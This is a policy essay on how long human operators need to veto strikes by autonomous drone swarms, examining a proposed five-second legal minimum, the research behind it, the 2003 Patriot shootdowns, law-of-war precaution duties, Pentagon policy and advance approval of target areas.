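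A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, acknowledged that weighing military advantage against civilian harm often means comparing "unlike quantities and values". It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh them differently, and that commanders would probably disagree among themselves in close cases. It still considered some cases clear: an attacker may not bomb a refugee camp because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. For less clear cases, the committee proposed relying on the judgment of a "reasonable military commander".

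The philosopher Thomas Hurka likewise holds, in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), that judging whether an act of war is proportionate involves comparing its benefits with its harms. Neither he nor the committee gives a ratio for weighing them, so their arguments support making the comparison but not setting *H* = 5*B*.

The best reply to the objection is that choosing a window already implies a price. In the example with one-minute exposures, lengthening the window from 5 seconds to 10 loses 66 hits and prevents 34 wrongful strikes for every 1,000 announcements, or 1.9 hits for each wrongful strike prevented. The price rises as the window grows:

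| Longer window | Hits lost for each wrongful strike prevented |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds instead of 5 | 1.9 |
| 20 seconds instead of 10 | 8.6 |
| 30 seconds instead of 20 | 33 |

A commander who chooses ten seconds from these four options acts as if a wrongful strike were between 1.9 and 8.6 times as bad as losing a correct one. If she says it is at least twenty times as bad, her window is too short by her own standard. Her choice has the same consequences even if she refuses to name a number. She also cannot treat a wrongful strike as infinitely bad and still allow strikes, because no operator in this example catches every error.

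This reply has limits. A commander who picks a ten-second window because a manual says so has not revealed how much she values a life, and she may not know her swarm's error rate. She may also follow a rule, such as requiring positive identification, for reasons other than its average results. Even when a choice of window does imply a value for a life, that value may be wrong. The attacker chooses the window and gains much of *B*, while people in the villages below bear much of *H*.

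The people on the attacker's side may disagree too. A designer might set the software's threshold assuming *H* = 5*B*, while the operator thinks *H* should be 20*B*. In Douer and Meyer's model, a person whose values differ greatly from the designer's relies less on the machine, even when the machine is better at recognising targets. Their numerical example explicitly sets the stakes of judging a non-target at two-thirds of those of judging a target, so readers can dispute the figure. Their conclusions about responsibility do not depend on it, but it would be hard to defend if the non-targets were civilians.

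Some veto windows are worse than an alternative whatever the value of *H*. If the drone needs ten seconds to fly to its last abort point, cutting the window from ten seconds to five gains no hits and leaves more errors uncaught. If wrong objects stay where they are, a three-second window loses right targets without preventing any wrongful strikes, so having no window is better, and not striking may be better still. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* calls the remaining options the efficient frontier, meaning that no alternative does at least as well on both cost and expected loss and better on one. A military can rule out windows that are not on the frontier without agreeing on *H*, but it has to settle on a range for *H* before it can choose among the rest.

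## The proposed five-second minimum and its evidence

A commander who refuses to put a value on *H* may still have to obey a legal minimum. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The group says it drew the number from research on drivers, soldiers and air-defence crews. That research gives good reasons for a minimum but much weaker reasons for setting it at five seconds.

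### What the rule would require

The rule would cover lethal decisions about people, vehicles, ships and aircraft. Commanders could waive it when a mission required, as long as the military notified Congress. Defences against munitions already in flight would be exempt. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a longer defence of the five-second minimum by Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives examples including Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds.

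The group calls five seconds "a floor, not a ceiling". Commanders could set longer windows where many civilians are present or the type of target is easy to misidentify. The group accepts that time alone is not enough, because operators also need training, a clear display and commanders who expect them to question the machine. It therefore proposes that Congress require certification before the Pentagon buys a system, with a document listing the system's known failures and unsuitable uses.

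The proposal does not settle what happens if the operator does nothing for five seconds. ARI wants "semi-autonomous" operation to be the default, which in Pentagon policy means that a human selects the target, an arrangement known as management by consent. But a law that copied only the delay would also permit management by exception, in which the swarm attacks unless someone objects during a five-second veto window.

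The proposal also does not limit how many countdowns can run at once. A swarm could start ten five-second countdowns together, which would leave its operator half a second per strike.

### Where three and seven seconds come from

ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time brings diminishing returns. Five seconds is halfway between these times. The main source is the experiment by Lu and colleagues with clips of motorway traffic.

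Two of its measures fit the seven-second figure, because errors in the number of cars and in the overall shape of the layout had levelled off by then. Errors about which lane the cars were in stopped falling after only three seconds, but errors in the cars' positions took 12 seconds to level off, and errors in their speeds were still falling at 20. The experiment could therefore support a window of three seconds, seven, or more than 20, depending on what the operator needs to know.

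ARI describes the improvement up to seven seconds as a gain in comprehension, but Lu and colleagues say their task mostly tested perception, because participants did not have to work out which cars mattered. Of the skills tested, judging speed was the closest to predicting what would happen next, and it was the one still improving at 20 seconds. An operator who has to decide whether men beside a lorry are loading rockets needs to interpret what they are doing as well as count them.

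Lu and colleagues also warn that they may have underestimated the time people need. Their participants came from an engineering university, where spatial skills tend to be above average, and had no other task. They were already looking at the screen when each clip began, so the clip lengths measure only viewing time. A veto window also has to cover noticing the alert and finding the target. The operator in the invented strike took four seconds to find the lorry in the picture, so a five-second window would have left her one second to judge its load and press cancel. Lu and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend a single warning time for all traffic situations.

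The three-second lower bound is harder to trace. Lu and colleagues tested only clips of one, three and seven seconds, so their data cannot show that awareness begins at three seconds, and they did not test five seconds. Their paper mentions a pilot study with "an overall minimum of 3 s", which may be the source of ARI's figure, although ARI does not cite the pilot.

*A Method for Determining How Much Time People Need to Understand Traffic Situations* (Coster, 2015) describes that pilot. Seven men aged 20 to 27 watched simulated traffic and pressed the space bar when they felt ready to take over the car. The software was unstable, so only two of them finished, and Coster recorded 48 of the planned 70 trials. The fastest press came after 3.05 seconds, but Coster had told the men not to try to be as fast as possible, so people may be able to decide faster. His results also don't show whether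 the man who made that press had understood the traffic.

The pilot also produced a twelve-second figure, which Lu and colleagues describe as a generally sufficient viewing time. Coster inferred it from a gap in the stopping times at around twelve seconds. Some men had stopped a video earlier and others later, including one who let a video run for the full 30 seconds. Several told him afterwards that they had sometimes felt ready but waited for an easier moment, such as two cars drawing level. Neither figure is reliable, but anyone who accepts three seconds from this pilot as a minimum has equal reason to accept twelve as a comfortable time.

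Coster then chose the clip lengths for the main experiment, partly from the pilot and partly from what others had used:

| Clip length | Coster's reason for testing it |
|---|---|
| 1 second | To check whether three seconds was long enough, he needed something shorter |
| 3 seconds | Fastest key press in the pilot |
| 7 and 9 seconds | Earlier take-over studies had used similar times |
| 12 seconds | Gap in the pilot's stopping times |
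| 20 seconds | Mercedes-Benz used it in a concept truck |

The proposed five-second minimum is the midpoint between three seconds, which comes from one man's key press, and seven seconds, a length that earlier researchers happened to use.

In their introduction, Lu and colleagues cite better evidence for a low minimum, a 2015 driving experiment by Mok and colleagues. Few people handled a hazard safely with two seconds' warning, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better. Those drivers knew they had to act, which makes their task easier than a veto. The result still supports ARI's basic point that a few more seconds can matter a great deal when people have almost none.

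### Ten seconds of old data

ARI also gives an upper bound of ten seconds, which it treats as the point at which "just waiting can have real costs". It reports that delays of about ten seconds in position updates made soldiers worse at identifying targets. That finding comes from an experiment on out-of-date information, in which nobody had to wait.

In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) had 24 people play a soldier guarding a checkpoint. Simulated figures appeared one at a time, and participants had to shoot enemies and spare friends. A handheld map marked friendly soldiers with blue dots. In two of the four rounds, the dots showed where those soldiers had been ten seconds earlier. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres a second would be 15 metres from his dot.

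With the old positions, participants shot more friends but did not miss significantly more enemies. They hit over 90 per cent of enemies in every round. The harm was therefore more wrongful shots, which a longer veto window is meant to reduce, rather than lost targets, which are the risk of waiting. Bryant and Smith did not analyse response times because they could not tell when a participant had first noticed a figure. They call the choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary" and tested no other delay.

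The experiment suggests that operators should see live video during a veto window. A still picture taken when the countdown began would be ten seconds old by the end of a ten-second window. Labeling the picture with its age may not be a good substitute, since telling participants about the delay did not reduce their mistakes. In a first experiment, which had no rule about time, Bryant and Smith also found that people shot fewer friends when they had an up-to-date map, or a device on the rifle that lit up when aimed at a friend, than when they had neither.

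A real upper bound would have to come from how long targets stay exposed, and ARI offers no evidence on that.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 in two of the system's 11 engagements. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both cases. Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on the system for more than 35 years and helped investigate the accidents. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it one of the few real examples of management by exception.

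ARI relies mainly on the Tornado. It says, citing Hawley, that the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, and was in effect a witness. It also says that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, it makes no meaningful difference whether the system is in automatic or manual mode. A critic could fairly ask why the legal minimum should then be only five seconds.

ARI uses the ten-second figure in two senses. The first is the time from detection to impact, which includes the missile's flight, so the operator in the Tornado shootdown had less than that to decide whether to launch. ARI's hypothetical strike takes 22 seconds from detection to impact with a five-second veto window, so a five-second minimum does not imply a five-second engagement. But ARI also describes the under-ten-second period as the time available to override the machine, and in that sense the Tornado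 example counts against the five-second minimum. ARI replies that the shootdown does not prove five seconds would have saved the Tornado, and that a minimum only "can make a fix possible".

The F-18 case is better documented and shows how little a timer can do by itself. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

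A five-second announcement might have alerted him to what he had done. But the system had misclassified its target as a ballistic missile, and ARI would exempt defences against incoming munitions. When the exemption depends on how the system classifies its target, a misclassification can remove the safeguard against that error.

The officer also had a chance to cancel the engagement after launch, and an Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand because he had not done so. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He blames poor preparation and naive trust in the automation. Breaking Defense quotes his conclusion that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the investigation, described the crews' work as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute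 of panic.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives speed more weight, concluding that automation and the speed of automated action were probably enough to cause the Tornado shootdown, although other safeguards might have prevented it. It also explains why false alarms were so dangerous. In the first 30 days, Patriot batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If a system detected all nine attacks but mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, almost a third of its alerts would be false, and crews had learned to trust the system.

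### Too short, and long enough

To defend a ban on windows shorter than five seconds, ARI only has to show that such windows are too short, not that five seconds is enough, and it mostly avoids making the second claim.

The first claim is easy to prove for very short windows. People need about a quarter of a second to press a button when they see an expected flash, so nobody could judge a target and veto a strike in that time. The proof gets weaker as the window grows, because some operators will catch some errors. On the invented catch-rate curve from the previous section, operators veto 18 per cent of wrong targets in four seconds, 31 per cent in five and 42 per cent in six, with no sharp change at five.

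Experiments under easy conditions can still show that a window is too short, since a tired operator handling several alerts is unlikely to do better than a rested volunteer handling one. In the hidden-hazard experiments described earlier, drivers with six seconds missed more than half of the hazards. Drivers in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* needed at least eight seconds to match manual drivers. Five seconds is therefore probably too short to catch mistakes an operator has to search for.

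To show that a window is long enough, researchers would need to find that operators catch enough errors under hard conditions, with subtle errors, long shifts and simultaneous alerts. Nobody has run such a test. Someone would also have to decide what share of errors is enough, which would depend on how much harm a mistake does. In the earlier example, where a wrongful strike does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, operators need to catch 55 per cent of errors before striking is worthwhile. In five seconds they catch only 31 per cent. With one-minute exposures, 1,000 announcements then produce a loss of about 430*B*, compared with 1,100*B* with no window, but this is still worse than not striking at all. A five-second window could therefore be legal and reduce the loss without justifying the strike.

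ARI's best argument for a fixed number is that an inspector can check five seconds against a log, which is impossible with a phrase such as "appropriate levels of human judgment". Legislators often have to set a cutoff even when the evidence shows only a gradual change. However, the same argument would support six or eight seconds, and a manufacturer may treat whatever number Congress picks as the design target.

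### Would five seconds cost too much?

An enemy without such a rule could strike first, and ARI concedes that five seconds would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian weapons that engage at machine speed. It replies that American systems already work with delays, because data can arrive late or have to be processed by a distant computer. This reply is weak because those delays would add to the five seconds, and late data can itself cause mistakes. ARI adds that Aegis and Patriot leave their supervisors a few seconds to intervene. This shows that militaries can tolerate a pause, but ARI describes that pause as "low single-digit seconds", which may be less than the law would require.

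A stronger reply, based on dwell times, is that a five-second minimum would prevent few strikes unless targets are exposed for only seconds, and the waiver could cover those cases. But the rule would have little effect if one notice to Congress could waive it for a whole campaign.

### What Congress has done

By the summer of 2026, congressional committees had adopted some of ARI's aims but apparently not its five-second minimum. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Xiaodon Liang, 2026) describes the annual defence policy bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to intervene or stop them, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses, which could supply some of the missing evidence on how often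 operators catch errors. Liang mentions no minimum decision time. The House committee's version is less detailed and would direct the Pentagon to update its own policy. President Trump separately ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to rewrite Directive 3000.09.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the Senate draft in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* and criticised the House one. It also cited its own poll, in which 75 per cent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to both committees in June, ARI asked that a human approve each target with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This would require management by consent, a stricter standard than a five-second delay.

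In July three members of the House introduced a separate bill, the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, with an exemption for missile defence. One sponsor's office promises that a human decision-maker would always remain in the loop (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The word "or" may allow less, because a supervisor with a two-second veto arguably provides oversight.

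Small Wars Journal (2026), criticizing the bill from the other side, calls its intent noble but warns against turning it into a rigid requirement for real-time approval. That objection applies more to a rule requiring human approval of every strike than to a five-second delay with a waiver.

These debates have not produced a competing legal minimum in seconds. The other figures, such as the 20 seconds reported from Gaza or the 90 seconds in the Australian scenario, describe alleged or hypothetical practice.

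The July bill would require commanders, for five years, to check AI-generated targets against a source that did not come exclusively from AI. This could matter more than a few extra seconds because it could expose errors that an operator cannot see on her screen, if the second source is independent and up to date. The outdated records behind the strike on the school in Minab came from people, so a check against those records would have confirmed the mistaken target.

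## What the law requires and whether judgment can come earlier

The law of war gives attackers duties and leaves them to work out how much time those duties take, so a legal minimum in seconds would be new. The main text is Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on protecting civilians, which more than 170 states have joined. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but many of the same rules bind them as customary law.

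### Duties without a clock

Under Article 57, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Under Articles 50 and 52, attackers who are in doubt must treat a person as a civilian and presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not helping the enemy fight. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law-of-war manual in 2023. Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

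The duty to cancel lasts until impact. Suppose the operator in the invented strike recognises the drainage pipes at second 16, one second after the veto window has closed. The drone will hit at second 27 and can still turn away safely until second 24. If the software disabled her cancel button at second 15, she could not cancel a strike that could still physically be stopped. Designers therefore have a legal reason to keep the button working until the last abort point, however short a veto window they plan for.

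When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated that the duty to cancel applies only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. An operator with a two-second window has the authority but hardly the practical possibility, so on the British reading she would probably not be at fault for failing to stop the strike. The duty to verify would still apply to whoever set the two-second window and launched the swarm.

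A 1999 NATO strike shows how lawyers treat someone who has only seconds to react. On 12 April a crew released a guided bomb at a railway bridge in Serbia's Grdelica gorge, and a passenger train reached the bridge while the bomb was in flight. At least ten people died. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign for the UN war crimes tribunal thought that, even by a critic's estimate, the person guiding the bomb had less than seven or eight seconds. It found too little basis for investigating the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in aiming a second bomb at the bridge, a new decision made after the train had come into view, but they recommended no investigation of that either.

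### When the target is about to leave

Attackers can argue that urgency reduces what they have to check, because the law requires only feasible checks. Britain and several other states define "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances of the time, including military ones. If a launcher will be under the trees in twenty seconds, there is no time to send a patrol or wait for a second drone. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign called the duty to do everything feasible "high but not absolute".

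This argument is right about how much checking the law demands, but it doesn't establish how sure the attacker must be after checking. If the operator has used all twenty seconds and still cannot tell rocket tubes from drainage pipes, she is in doubt, and the presumption of civilian use applies. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol, even slight doubt obliges an attacker to ask for more information. If there is no time to get it, the attacker has to let the target go.

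Britain reads the rule on doubt more narrowly. In its view, the presumption of civilian status applies only when substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and it does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. This leaves room to argue about how much doubt should prevent a strike, but a shortage of time is still not evidence that a lorry is a launcher.

Urgency can also mean that the launcher is about to fire, and then letting it go may cost lives in the town it is aimed at. In the terms of the earlier calculation, a strike is worth making only if the chance that the target is right exceeds

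*H* / (*H* + *B*).

When a wrongful strike does twenty times as much harm as a right one does good, the attacker needs to be 95 per cent sure. If an imminent launch makes the strike five times as valuable, the required certainty falls to 80 per cent. If the launcher is only about to drive away, the strike is worth no more than before, so the required certainty stays at 95 per cent. Whether the law allows this lower threshold is disputed, and the protocol gives no percentage. An attacker who relies on the argument should at least have evidence of an imminent launch, which a short exposure alone does not provide.

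Attackers also create some of the urgency themselves. A military that could have flown the drone towards the target during the countdown, or kept another drone watching, could have done more to verify the target than a five-second window allowed. Article 57 covers people who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, so the haste of the strike is a weak excuse for a window chosen months earlier.

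Management by exception fits the rule on doubt badly, because an operator who is still undecided when the veto window expires has doubts, yet the strike proceeds. A military could reply that it had already verified the target sufficiently before the announcement, through the software's label and the commander's earlier orders, and that the veto is an extra precaution. This defence is coherent, but it depends much more on the reliability of the label and the orders than on the length of the window.

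### What American policy says

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". According to Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, the original 2012 version limited only the duration of engagements. He also notes that it told developers to "ensure" these results, which was a stronger demand.

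The timeframe is how long the weapon has to finish its task, and the directive sets no minimum time for the person supervising it to intervene. A swarm that allows two seconds for a veto would comply with this clause if it strikes inside the planned area within the planned half-hour. A commander could use the same clause to require more. If she states that she intends an operator to confirm each target, a strike without the operator's response does not match her intention, and the swarm has to stop or ask again.

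Other parts of the directive matter more for a veto window. It requires displays to show clearly which actions the operator must take and which the system will take, so a screen that leaves an operator unsure whether doing nothing permits the strike would not meet this requirement. It also requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons are exempt from this approval if they defend bases or crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and engage only equipment. A swarm sent to hunt launchers before they drive away would not qualify, because its urgency does not come from an incoming attack.

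A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. That list doesn't include the length of the veto window, so a unit could argue that cutting the window from twenty seconds to five only changes a setting, even though the cut may greatly reduce the share of errors the operator catches.

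The June 2026 presidential order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to rewrite the directive and also requires a review every year, CSIS reports. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* over what the update should contain. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. No revised text has surfaced, so the 2023 wording is the latest available for assessing a veto window.

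### What Geneva left open

The international talks have settled nothing about how much time a human needs. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to the conference president, Julien Thoni. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Most states had wanted a legally binding agreement, but the decision does not promise one.

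The preparatory texts use standards that can't be measured in seconds. A draft dated 18 December 2025 from the convention's expert group, CCW GGE LAWS, applies the ordinary rules on precautions to autonomous weapons and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One government could call a two-second veto appropriate to the context of a missile raid, and another could demand two minutes in a village.

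The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to United Nations transcripts, but governments can still read the agreed text differently. Türkiye said in a statement in the United Nations record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. A government that takes this view could accept the whole report and still field a swarm with a very short veto window, provided it thought the strikes complied with existing law.

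Thoni expects it to become clear over the next two years which weapons the law already forbids and which ones states can regulate. Such regulation could include a minimum time for judgment, but the November decision does not commit anyone to discuss one.

### Approving places, hours and target types in advance

If existing law sets no minimum time and the targets leave quickly, a military might do better to make the difficult judgments before take-off. The veto window would then be needed only for surprises. The most detailed recent version of this idea is the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an essay by Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI.

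Carey argues that approving each strike requires a working radio link, enough time and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. In his view, a hurried approval often launders the machine's judgment "through a human signature" rather than being a weaker form of human judgment. He wants commanders to exercise their judgment through two earlier decisions.

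In the first, the commander chooses what Carey calls a program, which sets the types of target the weapon may attack, the rules for attacking them and how much autonomy the weapon has. Commanders of Aegis warships already do this when they select a set of automatic responses to suit the expected threat. A swarm is harder to manage because a drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon's position and an empty field in a single flight, and jamming may stop anyone from changing its program on the way.

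The second decision therefore concerns the map. The commander divides the area into cells, gives each a risk rating and sets a ceiling on autonomy there for a limited time. Each weapon carries a certified rating for each type of task, and a cell with a higher risk demands a higher rating or a human decision. The farmland in the invented strike might look like this on such a map:

| Cell | Hours | What the swarm may do |
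|---|---|---|
| Empty fields beyond the river | 06:00 to 08:00 | Strike rocket launchers and tanks without further approval |
| Farm road and barns | 06:00 to 07:00 | Strike only if an operator consents |
| Village with a clinic | None | Observe only |

A drone that flies from the fields to the farm road changes its behaviour by itself, because it stores the boundary and carries a clock. When a period expires, it switches to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new map. If jamming then blocks a veto, the drone does not treat the lack of a veto as permission to attack. Armies already use similar measures, such as no-fire areas and "kill boxes", which are blocks of territory where commanders permit attacks for a set period.

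Boundaries work only if the drone navigates accurately. If a drone without satellite signals drifts by up to 10 metres a minute, its calculated position may be wrong by 300 metres after half an hour, and a line drawn 200 metres from the clinic would no longer protect it. Carey proposes certifying each weapon for how far it drifts and barring it from cells that need greater precision. In this example, that would mean a wider margin around the clinic or a shorter flight.

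An accurate map could justify a shorter veto window, because fewer announcements would be wrong. In the earlier calculation, cutting the share of wrong announcements from one in ten to one in fifty reduced the best window from 11 seconds to zero. But if a wrongful strike did twenty times as much harm as a right one did good, the best window at one in fifty was still about ten seconds.

Amir reported that in a 2026 Swedish test, a drone chose its own target but relied on a map drawn by humans. The test suggests that this combination is technically practical, but it provides much less evidence about safety. One successful strike on a test target cannot show how often a map is wrong, or what the drone would do if a civilian vehicle drove into an approved area after the map was drawn.

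### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position from military doctrine in *Meaningful Human Command*. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines. They trace the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who compared advance orders for autonomous systems with the directives patients write about their future medical care.

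They present this as a replacement for "meaningful human control", the phrase that long dominated the debate. In the literature they review, control is meaningful only if the operator can intervene and has enough time to understand the information and decide. They think this requirement limits systems that militaries buy for their speed. Moving the human's role from control to command means the operator no longer needs this time during the action, provided that the orders were adequate for the situations the machine encounters.

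Their worked example is a casualty evacuation. A commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital, and to ask before making any change of route that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without approval. While the vehicle is on the detour, the commander receives the notification and approves.

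That is sensible for an ambulance, since waiting by the tree could kill the patient, but it would be alarming in a weapon. A swarm that exceeded its limits when the link failed, because its commander wanted launchers destroyed, might kill people before she could object, and her later approval would not help them. Hepworth and colleagues would give a machine more freedom when it loses contact, while the Lieber Institute essay would give it less when its permission runs out. Militaries that use the language of command for swarms need to decide which of these they mean.

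Burak Oktenli, a researcher on the governance of autonomous systems, combines early judgment with a pause before the strike. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, he proposes that a weapon pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if it has no authority to continue. This amounts to management by consent with a deadline. A loitering munition near protected civilian infrastructure would need a human's explicit approval. He would also place the check outside the AI system, so that an enemy who deceives the software cannot bypass the limit.

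### How long an early judgment lasts

The main objection to deciding in advance is that fleeting targets appear where people and vehicles move. A commander can approve strikes on a stretch of road at six in the morning because it is empty. By seven a family may have driven back to fetch its belongings, but her approval still covers the road.

How fast an all-clear goes out of date depends on how often civilians arrive. If they arrive at random, on average once every *k* hours, the chance that at least one has entered the cell *t* hours after the last check is

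1 − e^(−*t*/*k*).

That chance reaches 5 per cent after about 0.051 × *k* hours. The figures below use invented arrival rates.

| Civilians arrive on average | Time until a 5% chance that someone has entered |
|---|---|
| Once a month | 37 hours |
| Once every ten hours | 31 minutes |
| Once every half-hour | 92 seconds |
| Once a minute | 3 seconds |

In closed, empty ground, a commander could approve a cell in the evening and still rely on that approval the next day. On a quiet village road the approval lasts about a minute and a half, and in a busy street it is out of date before an operator could react to an alert. The table is pessimistic in one respect, because people who enter may leave again, and the swarm would have to mistake them for a target before it harmed them. But civilians return in groups rather than at random when shelling stops or a road reopens, so a cell that was empty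 for a week can fill within an hour.

An outdated map can be worse than none if the military has shortened the veto window because of it. Suppose a map has reduced the share of wrong announcements from 10 per cent to 2, and the swarm now strikes without a veto window. If villagers return and the share rises back to 10 per cent before anyone updates the map, 1,000 announcements will produce 100 wrongful strikes instead of 20.

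Frequent updates would help, but they also take human time. A sector eight kilometres wide in a front-line belt 25 kilometres deep covers 200 square kilometres. If one officer reviews every one-kilometre cell each hour, she has 18 seconds for each. With 250-metre cells, she has little more than one second. Larger cells are quicker to review, but a single inhabited farmhouse would restrict a whole square kilometre. Software could show her only the cells that have changed, which would save a great deal of work as long as it detected the changes.

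Carey admits that getting the designations right and keeping them right "is the real work". He expects AI to become better than humans at classifying cells and would welcome machine-drafted maps if people make the final decision. He thinks commanders can choose cells large enough to allow proper review. Where the battle moves too quickly for that, an officer who approves machine-drafted cells every few seconds would be giving the same empty approval that Carey objects to for strikes.

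Another problem with relying on the window to catch only surprises is that, as the map improves, errors become rarer and an operator is likely to miss a larger share of them. A display could partly compensate by showing when someone last checked the cell and marking the people and vehicles that have entered since, instead of requiring the operator to judge whether a vehicle is a launcher. She might notice a van that was not there at six o'clock sooner than she could judge its load.

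Oktenli's *The Hour That Worked*, published by RUSI, contrasts two American operations to argue for making judgments in advance. In June 2025, seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 large bombs on two Iranian nuclear sites, and planners had matched each weapon to its target beforehand. In the 2026 campaign, American forces hit the school in Minab on the first day. Oktenli blames the school strike on the campaign's much faster targeting cycle, which he says never required anyone to ask whether nine-year-old data was still accurate.

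Minab fits the opposite argument at least as well. Officers had judged the building to be military years before the strike, under no time limit, and that early judgment had since become outdated. It had no expiry date to force someone to check the underlying record. The RUSI commentary calls for such validation, and concedes that a few fixed sites under years of surveillance are easier to strike accurately than a long list of targets assembled in days.

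It also raises a problem for alliances. A country that contributes forces to a joint operation can usually refuse a strike that breaks its own rules, a right known as a red card. A ten-second window on an American operator's screen gives a Danish or German officer no real chance to use the red card. An advance map could provide that chance, because each ally could inspect the cells and refuse some of them before take-off. Those refusals would have to carry over whenever someone redrew the map.

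### Tunnels, front lines and roads

Early judgment works best when a target is military by its nature and sits in a place that civilians cannot easily enter and that someone keeps watching. The aircraft that waited over known Iranian missile bases in 2026 roughly met these conditions. A launcher driving out of a military tunnel is a lawful target at any hour, and planners had months to study the tunnel mouth. The operator only has to look for something unexpected, such as a rescue crew digging out the entrance. If the drone is already overhead, a few seconds may be enough to notice something that obvious.

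Front-line ground in Ukraine is a mixed case. Carey cites a Ukrainian commander's description of a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side where drones make movement close to suicidal. Few civilian vehicles are likely to drive there, so approving strikes on tanks and guns in advance is reasonable. But some civilians stay in villages near the front, and others leave in any vehicle they can find, so strikes on vans or people on foot would need a fresh judgment each time. Soldiers can also surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and Additional Protocol I then forbids attacks on them. Even in a cell with no civilians, an approval given in advance cannot account for which soldiers will later be protected in this way.

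On open roads and in inhabited places, the objection is stronger than the case for early judgment. Any map of approved cells would have failed against the Serbian forces who mixed with civilians in Kosovo. It would also have failed against the Iranian launchers disguised as trucks, because a commander who approves "trucks" in advance approves nearly everything on the road. She can still use the map to rule places out. A clinic or a school is off limits at any hour, and a swarm that will not strike one protects people even when its operator has no time to look.

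Individuals are the hardest targets to approve by type. Under the protocol, civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A farmer who helps to load a rocket may be a lawful target while he does so and a protected civilian once he has gone home for good. What he did at six o'clock is not a reliable guide to his status at seven, so somebody has to judge his actions shortly before the strike and be able to cancel it.
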